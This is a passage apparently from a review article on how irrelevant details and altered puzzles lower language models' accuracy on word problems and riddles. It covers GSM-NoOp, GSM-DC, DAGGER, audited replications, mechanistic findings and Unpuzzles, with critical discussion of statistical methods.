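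The training experiments on GSM-DC are more informative because Yang and colleagues controlled the problems their model was trained on. This let them directly test Mirzadeh and colleagues' suggestion that training without irrelevant details lowers accuracy on problems that contain them. They trained copies of LLaMA-3.2-1B, a very small Meta model, on 30,000 problems of up to 15 steps. Some copies were trained on problems without distractors, and others on problems with a light, medium or heavy load of them. For two-step problems, a heavy load meant five or more distractors.

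| Distractors in training | Test problems without distractors | Test problems with distractors | Longer test problems with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 35.9% | 13.2% |
| Light | 67.3% | 64.8% | 6.9% |
| Medium | 69.4% | 65.8% | 7.2% |
| Heavy | 82.3% | 78.0% | 18.6% |

The first two columns give step accuracy on problems of up to 15 steps, and the last gives it on problems of 16 to 22. The copy trained without distractors lost 46 points when they appeared, while the one trained on a heavy load lost only 4. For this model at least, the training problems explain most of the loss. The benefit was less regular than the paper's general advice to train on distractors suggests, since light and medium loads lowered accuracy on clean problems by more than 12 points.

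No copy did well on problems longer than those in its training. A search method that used a second model to score partial solutions and continued the most promising ones raised the best result from 18.6% to 24.2%. Being able to ignore irrelevant sentences was evidently not enough when the model could not carry out the necessary steps. All these results come from a single one-billion-parameter model and sentences with fixed wording, so larger models trained on ordinary text may respond differently.

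*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, November 2026) used far more distractors and found a much smaller drop in accuracy. It tested 16 models with publicly downloadable weights on rules of the form "if X then Y", where X and Y were meaningless random strings. Four of the rules linked a starting fact to the conclusion in question, and between 1 and 128 others were irrelevant. Fifteen of the models scored at least 95% at every number of irrelevant rules up to 32, and nine of them did so up to 128.

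The other models' accuracy fell at different numbers of irrelevant rules. Llama 3.1 8B scored 90% with 32 rules, and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 65% with 64. Three more models fell to 80% with 128. Each score comes from only 20 questions, so even a model that answered all of them correctly could still have a true accuracy of about 84%.

The design may also overstate how well the models resist distractors. The correct answer to every question in this part of the test was "True", so a model that always gave that answer would score 100% without reading the rules. Some of the models do seem to favor "True". When Islam and colleagues added a premise that contradicted the chain, the expected answer became "Indeterminate", but the seven models without reasoning training almost never gave that answer and usually answered "True". A set with equal numbers of true and false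 conclusions would give better evidence that the models had ignored the distractors.

Even without this flaw, the task is easier than GSM-DC because it requires no arithmetic and almost none of the irrelevant rules share a symbol with the relevant ones, so a model can find the chain by matching strings. In GSM-DC, the distractors mention the same campuses and supermarkets as the solution and are often calculated from quantities on the solution path. Fifteen distractors of that kind can plausibly lower accuracy more than 128 unrelated rules.

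### What the added sentences are about

Some later researchers regard the irrelevant sentences in GSM-IC as too easy to ignore. In *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example from another dataset, in which a pet store sells cats while its humidity rises from 50% to 70%. A model can learn that humidity never matters, so they had GPT-3.5 write distractors that fit the story. In one problem, Albert buys two large pizzas with 16 slices each and two small ones with 8 each. The question is how many slices he eats if he finishes everything he bought, and the distractor is that a medium pizza has 12 slices.

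Llama 2 7B solved 62.0% of the original GSM8K problems, about 56% of the problems in two earlier sets with distractors, and 40.2% of those in the new set. The larger drop on the new set fits the idea that relevant-looking details are harder to ignore, but faulty questions may have added to it. GPT-3.5 checked its own drafts, and one rejected draft gave Betty an extra $2 towards a wallet, which changed the answer from $5 to $3. The process included no human check for similar mistakes it missed.

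Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026), in *†DAGGER*, took 1,250 Bangla problems from two translated collections, MGSM and MSVAMP, and had a language model add distractors without changing the original text. GPT-4.1 and a native Bangla speaker with mathematical training then checked that the answers stayed the same, leaving 3,685 modified problems with an average of 2.7 distractors each.

The question about Oliver's kiwis can illustrate the three kinds of distractors. A related-entity distractor gives the same sort of quantity for someone else, such as the number of kiwis Oliver's sister picked. An orthogonal-attribute distractor gives a property of the right objects that the question doesn't ask about, such as their weight. A null-effect event changes nothing, as when Oliver plans to sell a dozen kiwis and then decides not to.

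Related-entity distractors did the most harm, with error rates from 46% to 94% across groups of models. The ranges were 24% to 81% for orthogonal attributes and 27% to 86% for null-effect events. These rates include problems the models would have failed without the distractors, so they overstate the harm, but the order of the three kinds is still informative. It agrees with the GSM-IC finding that a sentence does more damage when its topic and characters are close to those of the problem. Null-effect events also caused many errors, even though the event is explicitly cancelled or reversed in the text.

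| Model | MGSM, original | MGSM, with distractors | MSVAMP, original | MSVAMP, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 38.4% | 13.7% | 53.7% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.8% | 26.3% | 60.7% | 28.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.8% | 54.3% | 72.3% | 48.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B (reasoning) | 88.0% | 70.5% | 81.1% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B with DAGGER | 78.4% | 64.0% | 78.8% | 66.8% |

The largest loss was 40.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 3B on MSVAMP. The smallest was 3.2 points, for a model that had solved only 26.4% of the original problems and so had little accuracy to lose. The two reasoning models in the study lost between 14 and 20 points. All of these models are fairly small, and Bangla makes up little of most models' training text. Without a test of the same distractors in English, we cannot tell how much of the loss comes from the language.

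DAGGER, the method in the last row of the table, works much like the construction of GSM-DC in reverse. The model turns a problem into a graph, marks each quantity as relevant or as a distractor, and leaves the arithmetic to a program. After training, Gemma 3 12B lost 12 to 14 points instead of about 23, even though its training problems had no added distractors. Marking the distractors accounts for some of the gain. At an earlier stage of training, the version that marked them scored 65.4% on MSVAMP with distractors and the version that didn't scored 60.4%, while their scores on the original problems were almost equal. Qwen 3 8B was still at least as accurate in every column, but it wrote about nine times as much text per problem.

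Even sentences with no connection to the problem can lower accuracy. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) added one of three sentences to the end of 225 mathematics problems. The sentences were advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, a statement that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question about whether the answer could be around 175. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had an error rate of 1.5% on the original problems and 4.5% with the added sentences.

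A problem counts toward the 4.5% if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, so the model had three chances to make a mistake. If each attempt had the usual 1.5% error rate and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.985³, or 4.4%. The error rate of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs rose from about 2.8% to 8.0%, and the same calculation gives 8.2%. Three attempts could therefore produce error rates close to those reported even if the added sentences did no harm. However, real errors tend to cluster on hard problems, which would make the expected rates lower than these calculations suggest.

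The separate results for each sentence are a fairer test. The question about 175 doubled R1's error rate, but it is hardly irrelevant, since it proposes an answer. The advice about saving raised R1's error rate by 70%. According to the abstract, the fact about cats more than doubles the chance of an error. But if the results follow the paper's numbering of the sentences, it had no effect on R1 and raised the smaller model's error rate by only 24%. With error rates this low, either figure could depend on a handful of answers. Rajeev and colleagues also found that R1's responses became at least twice as long in about 16% of cases, so an added sentence can lengthen a response without changing the answer.

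### Differences between models

Larger models in the same family usually lose less accuracy. In the Bangla tests, the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 lost 28.5 points on MGSM, and the 12-billion version lost 22.5. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) tested Meta's older Llama 2 models with prompts of 16 exemplars, a quarter to all of which contained distractors. The smaller models lost more on complex word problems, where they had more trouble separating the relevant quantities from the rest. On simple problems, size had no consistent effect, perhaps because following the answer format mattered as much as the arithmetic.

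Size explains less of the difference between models when they come from different developers or periods. *DERELAB* (2026) tests whether models revise their conclusions correctly as new information arrives, and some of the updates are irrelevant to the answer. In the easier cases, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly changed its answer after 36.2% of the irrelevant updates, the 70-billion-parameter version after 15.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 after 0.9%. Two newer open models with about half as many parameters as the larger Llama had even lower rates, 0.3% for Gemma 4 31B and 0.2% for Qwen3 32B.

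Irrelevant information can change a model's confidence without changing its answer. *DERELAB* also compares how far confidence moves after relevant and irrelevant updates. GPT-5.1 almost never gave a wrong answer because of an irrelevant update, but relevant updates moved its confidence only 1.29 times as much as irrelevant ones in the easier cases and 1.33 times as much in the harder ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio was 0.68 in the easier cases, meaning that irrelevant updates moved its confidence more than relevant ones did.

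## Whether the added details are really irrelevant

GSM-NoOp, the set of questions that includes Oliver's kiwis, produced much larger losses than any of these tests. A single added clause lowered one model's accuracy by more than 65 percentage points. In the 2026 rerun, almost all of the loss disappeared once the researchers removed ambiguous questions. The size of the effect therefore depends on who judges a clause to be irrelevant and how they judge it.

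### The GSM-NoOp results

Mirzadeh and colleagues built the set from their GSM-Symbolic templates. Each number in a template has a range of values and must meet conditions, such as divisibility, that keep the answer a whole number. They read ten random versions of each template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models solved.

Each GSM-NoOp question includes an added clause that seems relevant but calls for no calculation ("NoOp" is short for "no operation"). GSM-Symbolic, the paper that introduced the dataset, does not report how these clauses were written or whether other readers agreed that they were irrelevant.

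They also made harder versions by adding clauses that change the answer. One question asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, which comes to $31. One added clause lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes, so the answer becomes $24. A second takes 25% off bills above $10, which reduces the $24 to $18. Every prompt included eight worked GSM8K problems before the question.

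| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | One useful clause | Two useful clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 53.8% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
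| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The loss of more than 65 points is the difference between Phi-3-mini's 18.0% and its score on GSM8K. The second column is a fairer baseline because its questions come from the same templates. Against that baseline, Phi-3-mini lost 62.7 points, GPT-4o lost 31.8 and o1-preview lost 15.3.

Adding a useful clause lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only 1 point and did not lower o1-preview's, so neither the length of the question nor extra arithmetic can explain the larger drop from the irrelevant clause. These models used relevant clauses well but had trouble ignoring irrelevant ones. Copying and cooperative reading could both produce this pattern.

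Mirzadeh and colleagues then tried to help the models with better worked examples. In one experiment, the eight examples in the prompt were versions of the test question without the irrelevant clause, so the prompt contained the correct steps eight times. Most of the scores they highlight barely changed, although some weaker models did much better. In another experiment, the examples were eight other GSM-NoOp questions with solutions that ignored the irrelevant clauses. Llama 3 8B did no better than before, and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

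They concluded that the models had a deeper flaw that neither exemplars nor fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task) would easily fix. The claim about fine-tuning goes beyond their evidence. They fine-tuned a model on questions with extra useful clauses, not irrelevant ones. The small model that Yang and colleagues trained on heavily distracting problems lost only 4 points when distractors appeared.

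The exemplar results fit poorly with two of the explanations. The prompt contained the right solution pattern eight times, so a model that only copied patterns should have followed it. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), who reanalysed the published scores, remark that the models may struggle to match patterns within a prompt. If the models were instead reading the clauses cooperatively, eight solutions that ignore such clauses should have made the writer's intention clear. The evidence against cooperative reading comes from two small models of 2024, so it is weak evidence about newer ones.

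Two other published failures show how much the added clauses vary in relevance. In the first, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and a ream of paper at $19. The question is how much he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The correct answer is $291. o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, which is what the goods would have cost last year. It is hard to see a sensible reading on which Liam owes that amount now.

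In the other, someone buys 10 loaves at $9 each and 10 muffins at $3 each. How much more do the loaves cost than the muffins, if the buyer plans to donate 3 loaves and 2 muffins? The intended answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini both left out the donated food and answered $39. Giving food away doesn't change what it cost, so $60 is the better answer. But the donation is worded as a condition ("if we plan to donate"), which suggests that it affects the answer.

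### A replication with audited clauses

Apple did not release the GSM-NoOp questions, so outsiders can judge only the few in the paper. The researchers who repeated the experiment in March 2026 had to make their own. They took 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, ten from each template, and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 add one irrelevant but plausible numerical statement to each, using the three published examples as a guide. After they threw out malformed results, 945 questions remained.

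Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then labelled each clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. GPT-5.5 labelled 117 clauses, or 12% of the total, as truly irrelevant, even though Claude had been instructed to avoid ambiguity. The main analysis kept only those 117 clauses.

The researchers tested the version of GPT-4o that was current when GSM-Symbolic appeared, Claude Opus 4.6, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On the full set of 945 questions, accuracy fell by almost the same amount as in the original study. On the 117 audited questions, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

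| Clauses the audit kept | Clauses the audit rejected |
|---|---|
| A shop takes 15% off orders of 50 or more anchors, and the order is smaller | A review found that three of Qasim's baskets were worth 2 points, not 3 |
| Luis took 3 unpaid days off in February, and the question is about a later total | The items were on sale for €12 each last month |
| Four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls | The same bags held 8 kg each last season |

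The clause about Qasim clearly doesn't belong in the test. On the natural reading, his total falls by 3 points, but the answer key would count that answer as wrong. If Apple's set contained many clauses like this, part of the reported loss in accuracy came from errors in the questions. The researchers go further and conclude that the models were reading the clauses cooperatively, as if they were meant to be relevant.

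Not all of their examples support this. The audit rejected last month's sale price but kept Luis's days off in February, although the old price has no more bearing on today's cost than the days off have on a later total. One difference is that the old price gives a second value for a quantity the solution needs, so it is easier to use by mistake. The question about Liam, which mentions last year's prices, would probably have failed the audit for the same reason, although o1-preview's answer to it was plainly wrong.

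### Weaknesses of the audit

For a model that normally answers 95% of questions correctly, the margin of error on 117 independent questions is about 4 points either way. The real margin is wider because the questions came from only 100 templates, so some must share one. The replication therefore rules out anything close to GPT-4o's original loss of 32 points on these clauses, but not a loss of 3 or 4 points, which would nearly double the errors of a model that usually gets 5% wrong.

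The two auditors also agreed poorly. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two judges, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

so 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The auditors' kappa was 0.32. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the clauses and Claude kept 36%, so they would have agreed on about 61% of the clauses by chance. If the kappa refers to the choice between keeping and rejecting a clause, they actually agreed on about 73%.

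Those figures imply that Claude kept roughly 100 of the 117 clauses that GPT-5.5 kept, so the two models differed mainly in how strict they were. The losses were indistinguishable from zero on Claude's larger selection, so the result doesn't depend on using GPT-5.5's stricter one.

A bigger problem is that both auditors were language models. If old prices mislead language models much more than people, a model that audits a clause about an old price may make the same association and label the clause ambiguous. The audit would then remove exactly the questions that models get wrong, and the remaining questions would show no loss of accuracy, whatever caused the errors. Claude Opus 4.6 was especially unlikely to be a neutral judge because it wrote the clauses, audited them and then took the test.

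Models still lost accuracy in tests that more firmly guarantee the added details are irrelevant, such as GSM-DC and the Bangla problems of Al Nazi and colleagues. Yang and colleagues found that the distractors in GSM-DC led to more arithmetic errors as well as unnecessary steps. Mistaking a detail for a relevant one could explain the unnecessary steps, but not the arithmetic errors. These studies mostly used smaller or older models than the replication did, so they don't contradict its result for Claude Opus 4.6.

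*GSM-Plus* (2024) changes GSM8K questions in eight ways, one of which is adding distractors. Every model in the study was less robust to distractors than the human participants were. If the questions had simply been unclear, people should have had similar trouble with them.

### Where the irrelevant clause takes effect

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, treat the failure as real and try to find where it happens inside a model. They rebuilt GSM-NoOp with a human in the loop and released their questions, so others can now inspect the clauses. They also made a control set, GSM-Filler, whose questions match the NoOp questions in structure, length and numbers, but the added clause is a neutral description. A model that fails on the NoOp version and succeeds on the filler version must be responding to the clause's content, since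 the two versions otherwise match.

They mainly studied Llama 3.3 70B, which processes text through 80 successive layers. By about layer 22, the model's internal state no longer contains the names and other surface details of the story. The model has selected the operations to perform by layer 36, brings in the numbers around layer 40 and computes the result in the remaining layers.

Qu and Gomes located the planning stage with activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. They paired questions that differed only in one needing an extra operation, and copied the state for the simpler question into the run for the longer one. Copying it before layer 22 made the longer question's correct answer as unlikely as it was for the simpler question. By layer 36, copying it had only 21% of that effect, because the model had already formed its plan from the longer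 question.

Irrelevant clauses cause errors at this planning stage. Qu and Gomes traced these errors to a small group of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. When they strengthened the heads that counteract the mistaken plan, the model correctly answered about half of the questions it had failed.

Faulty arithmetic is therefore unlikely to have caused these errors, but the question may still be misleading. A model that reasonably took the five small kiwis to be excluded would also plan a subtraction, presumably in the same layers. Determining whether that reading is reasonable requires finding out how people understand the question.

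### The dispute about names and numbers

A separate criticism of GSM-Symbolic concerns the versions with new names and numbers but no irrelevant clause. Ivanova and colleagues tested whether each model's score on these versions differed from its score on the 100 originals by more than chance would explain. Of the 25 models, three did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better. When they analyzed seven largely unrelated models as a group, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

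Even that count of four differences may be too high. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' table, Gemma 7B and its instruction-trained version have different scores on the originals but the same 25.6% on the new versions. The two versions of Llama 3 8B likewise share a score of 74.6%. It looks as though someone entered one model's result for both. Two of the four differences depend on these shared scores, since base Gemma 7B is one of the three models that got significantly worse and base Llama 3 8B is the one that improved.

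A later rerun supports this suspicion. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models. Base Gemma 7B scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the new versions, so its large decline disappeared. Base Llama 3 8B fell from 55.0% to 47.4%, whereas the original table shows a gain of 13.6 points. Other differences between the two studies may come from changes in the models or small details of the prompts.

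Długosz and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, a statistical method that allows some problems to be harder than others. For each language model, they estimated

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × v + u

where v is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, and u is a separate adjustment for each of the 100 base problems. The value of b then shows how much the new versions lower the odds of success after allowing for the difficulty of each problem. To see how uncertain b was, they repeated the estimate 2,000 times on random selections of the base problems.

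The decline was statistically significant for 8 of the 20 models. With 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about one false positive is likely. After a correction for this, only the drop in accuracy of Microsoft's phi-2, from 60.0% to 39.7%, was still significant.

The other models may still have been affected. Nineteen of the 20 did worse on the new versions, and the average change was a loss of 5.3 points. A hundred original questions are too few to establish a loss of that size for a single model. But the 19 declines are not independent evidence, because the models all answered the same original questions.

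Larger numbers account for some of the decline. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that one published template draws a total between 100 and 500, although the original question had 62. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic in this template right 82.1% of the time, compared with 86.6% for a range that includes the original numbers. That 4.5-point gap is close to the model's overall loss of 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the same change made a difference of only 0.8 points.

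Długosz and colleagues confirmed that numbers in the new versions were larger across the whole set, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had said. They measured the load in each question by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers, so that 10 and 100 together count as 3. After they allowed for this load, the decline was no longer significant in four of the eight affected models. Phi-2's decline also disappeared when it wrote Python code for a computer to run, which suggests that it had trouble with the arithmetic rather than with choosing the steps. For two other models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the researchers found no better explanation than patterns copied from training data.

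Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a question should get it right every time, so each answer should not be treated as a weighted coin toss. This argument is reasonable when a name changes but less convincing when a number changes, because a solver can understand a problem and still make a mistake on harder arithmetic.

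None of this undermines the NoOp result. Długosz and colleagues left irrelevant clauses out of their study. Ivanova and colleagues found that every model did significantly worse on GSM-NoOp. They called it the most interesting part of the GSM-Symbolic paper and suggested telling models that some information might be irrelevant, as Shi and colleagues had done with GSM-IC.

On newer models, changing names and numbers has only a small effect. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports losses on GSM-Symbolic of 1.3 points for GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.5 for Llama 4 Maverick.

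### Large swings on a single problem

Accuracy can differ greatly between versions of one problem even when the average loss is small. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) studied a problem in which Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must say how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. The number of brothers is irrelevant, although the question would look odd without it.

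The researchers tried four pairs of numbers, none above 7, and asked each version at least 30 times. GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another. They ran 60 trials of GPT-4 per version with each style of prompt, so chance would typically move a score by no more than about 6 points. GPT-4 averaged 48% over the four versions and several prompts, a figure that doesn't show how much its accuracy varied between versions.

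Neither large numbers nor unclear wording can explain such swings, because the sums are trivial and the wording is identical in every version. Any doubt about whether Alice has half-siblings would apply equally to all four pairs of numbers. The models also did well on control questions about the same family, such as how many siblings Alice has or how many girls there are in total. They could evidently handle the family relations and the addition, but could not reliably combine them.

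Familiarity with the problem greatly affected accuracy. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released shortly after the Alice question became public, answered all four versions well but did badly on a close variant that the researchers had not yet published. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original question, its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions but stayed low on the variant. This is good evidence that a model can learn a narrow solution pattern that looks like general skill, though it doesn't prove that Claude did.

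Reasoning models did better on average, but many still varied widely. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59%. A smaller model trained on R1's outputs scored 0.3%, despite getting 94% on MATH-500, a set of much harder problems. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied little and averaged above 70% across three related problems.

Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that they tested too few variations, using four to six sets of numbers for each problem. Their results show that severe failures occurred in models of 2024 and early 2025, but not how common such failures were across ordinary problems. They also note that GSM-Symbolic, which covers 100 problems, provides no conclusive evidence that strong models such as GPT-4o break down when only the names and numbers change.

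### A test with human judges

Researchers could find out how much of the NoOp effect comes from faulty questions by publishing a full set of questions and having people judge which details are relevant. GSM-SEM shows that this is practical. Singh and colleagues rewrote the stories in GSM8K problems while keeping the calculations the same, and two annotators from a pool of six checked every question. The annotators rated fewer than 3% of the questions below the standard for high quality, and the researchers released only those that met it.

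GSM-SEM can't settle this question, because it changes the whole story instead of isolating an irrelevant clause. Its filter also has the opposite bias to the replication's. Three reference models first answered each question. If they were all right or all wrong, the researchers kept the question only when its similarity to the original fell within a set range. This favours questions on which models disagree, so the accuracy losses may be larger than a random sample would show. A fair test of irrelevant clauses should not use any model's answers or judgments to choose the questions.

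Having people solve the questions would also be better than having them label the clauses. Someone who is asked whether last month's price could matter may say yes, then ignore it when working out what to pay today. If several people answered each question independently, researchers could keep every question, report how many people gave the intended answer, and compare models with people question by question. If nearly everyone says that Liam should pay $291 and a model says $261.90, the model has made a mistake.

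Each question would need three companion versions. The first would have no added clause, and the second would have neutral filler with the same number, as in GSM-Filler. The third would keep the tempting clause but state that it doesn't affect the answer, like the version of the kiwi question that says the rotten ones count.

The set would also have to be much larger than 117 questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 92%, researchers would need about 1,000 independent questions in each condition. Comparing each question with its own base problem would lower that number, while taking many questions from the same template would raise it.

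## Familiar puzzles with one premise changed

A famous puzzle with one premise changed can show more clearly than the kiwi question whether a model has remembered the original. The model's working can be evidence as well as its answer, because it may include steps that only the original puzzle needs.

### Traces of the original solution

Malek and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, looked for such traces in Unpuzzles, their set of 97 trivialized puzzles. One form of the remainder argument for the chameleon puzzle tracks P + 2Y, where P is the number of purple chameleons and Y is the number of yellow ones. When a purple and a yellow chameleon meet, both turn maroon, so P + 2Y falls by 3. A meeting of purple and maroon raises it by 3, and a meeting of yellow and maroon leaves it unchanged. The remainder when P + 2Y is divided by 3 therefore stays the same.

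| Purple, yellow, maroon | Remainder at the start | Remainder if all purple | If all yellow | If all maroon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 15, 17 (original) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15, 15, 17 (edited) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Maroon has the right remainder in the edited puzzle, whereas no colour does in the original. The remainder alone doesn't prove that the whole island can turn maroon, but the easy solution, pairing off the purple and yellow chameleons, doesn't require remainders.

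OpenAI's o1 used the remainder argument on the edited puzzle anyway. Its answer of "yes" was correct, but it had shown only that an all-maroon island was not ruled out. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also used remainders and answered "no". It ruled out an all-maroon island because it calculated the remainder of 47 divided by 3 as 1. The correct remainder is 2, which would have left that outcome possible.

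Four annotators read the models' solutions to the edited puzzles and marked any that wrongly included material from the original versions. They skipped solutions from o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which often gave only a final answer.

| Model | Original puzzles | Edited puzzles | Wrong answers with traces of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% | 73 of 80 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 63 of 78 |
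| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9% | 27.8% | 51 of 70 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0% | 34.0% | 54 of 64 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4% | 38.1% | 52 of 60 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 37 of 50 |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 32 of 39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | not assessed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 30 of 36 |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | not assessed |

Every model did worse on the easy versions, and at least 73% of each assessed model's wrong answers contained traces of the original. Of o1's 39 wrong answers, 22 were nearly identical to the original puzzle's solution.

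Some of the solutions contradict themselves. In one puzzle, four people and their supplies, weighing 290 kg in total, must cross a river. The edited version raises the boat's limit from 100 kg to 300 kg, so one crossing is enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added up the weights and wrote that the total was within the limit, but then wrote that they couldn't all cross at once and proposed five crossings.

Another puzzle originally asks how many ducks there are if two are in front of a duck, two are behind a duck and one is in the middle. Three ducks in a line fit this description. The edited version puts two ducks in front of a chicken, two behind it and one to its left, so there are five ducks. o1 still answered three, and said that "Chicken" was the nickname of one of the ducks.

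Small edits mislead models less often than the scores suggest. The people who wrote the edits were instructed to check that large models still gave the old answer or solution, and to try again if they didn't, so every edit in the set had already fooled at least one model. This selection affects the size of the drop more than the evidence from the solutions, because a puzzle's difficulty alone doesn't explain why a model would arrive at a nickname for a duck.

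### The same logic in a new setting

All nine models in Malek and colleagues' second test did better on the 64 puzzles with new settings, such as the one with football fans, than on the edited originals. This suggests that the familiar wording, and not just the logic, caused some of their errors. The gain varied greatly between models.

GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 33% to 52% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 53% to 70%. The gains were smaller for DeepSeek-R1 (67% to 73%) and o3 (75% to 80%). o3 had solved only 73% of the original puzzles, so the edits did not lower its accuracy in this test.

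These scores are not comparable with those in the table above. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 91 of the 97 original puzzles in the first test, so it solved at least 58 of the 64 that were kept for the second. Its 72% in the second test is only about 46 of 64, so the two tests must have used different answers or different grading.

Selection also favoured the rewritten puzzles. o1 and a Gemini Flash model wrote them, and the researchers kept a rewritten puzzle only if the model that wrote it could solve it. They had chosen the edited puzzles because models failed them, so some improvement was likely even if familiarity had no effect. o3's gain is about three puzzles, which the selection could easily explain. GPT-4o's gain of about 12 puzzles is stronger evidence that familiarity matters.

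A better test would also put the original, difficult puzzles in new settings. If models rely on memory, unfamiliar settings should lower their accuracy on the difficult versions and raise it on the easy ones. Selecting easy rewrites could not produce both effects.

### Riddles with the trick removed

In one popular riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, spends three days there and leaves on Friday. The trick is that his horse is named Friday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the day he leaves to Monday, so the riddle can be answered by taking the words in their ordinary sense. The researchers, all at Princeton University, took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each with a similar small edit. They do not report discarding edits that failed to fool a model.

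They put all 60 questions to nine models ten times each, which gave 5,400 responses. The prompt called each question a word problem and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the responses and judged whether each explanation took the question literally or relied on a trick. A person independently graded 240 of the responses and agreed closely with Claude. The researchers left out 87 responses that were missing or whose strategy was unclear.

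| Model | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles | Riddles recalled almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
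| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |

On average, the models got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of their failures on altered riddles, they had looked for a trick. Claude Opus 4.6 used a trick on an estimated 78% of the altered riddles, compared with an estimated 3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Unlike the models, people did better on the altered riddles. A hundred adults recruited through the university each wrote down answers to three genuine riddles and three altered ones, with no time limit. They got 50.5% of the genuine riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones, so removing the tricks had made the riddles easier for people, as intended. Of their errors on the genuine riddles, 57.6% came from taking the riddle literally.

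Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, beat the human average on both kinds of question, even though it scored 10 points lower on the altered ones than on the originals. The figures for individual models are imprecise because there were only 30 riddles. Repeating each question ten times shows how consistently a model answers it, but does not add new riddles.

#### Strict and permissive scoring

These percentages come from permissive scoring, which accepts any answer that resolves the question logically. The researchers had planned to accept only the intended answer to each riddle, but when they read the responses, they found that some questions had other good answers. In the tested version of the cowboy riddle, the cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday. He could have arrived just after midnight and left that same morning, so his horse need not be called Sunday.

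Under strict scoring, people got 36.7% of the genuine riddles and 77.4% of the altered ones. The scoring method changes the human score by almost 14 points on the genuine riddles, much more than on the altered ones. Under both methods, people did better on the altered riddles and models did better on the genuine ones, so the main result doesn't depend on the scoring change, which the researchers made after seeing the answers.

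#### The memorization test

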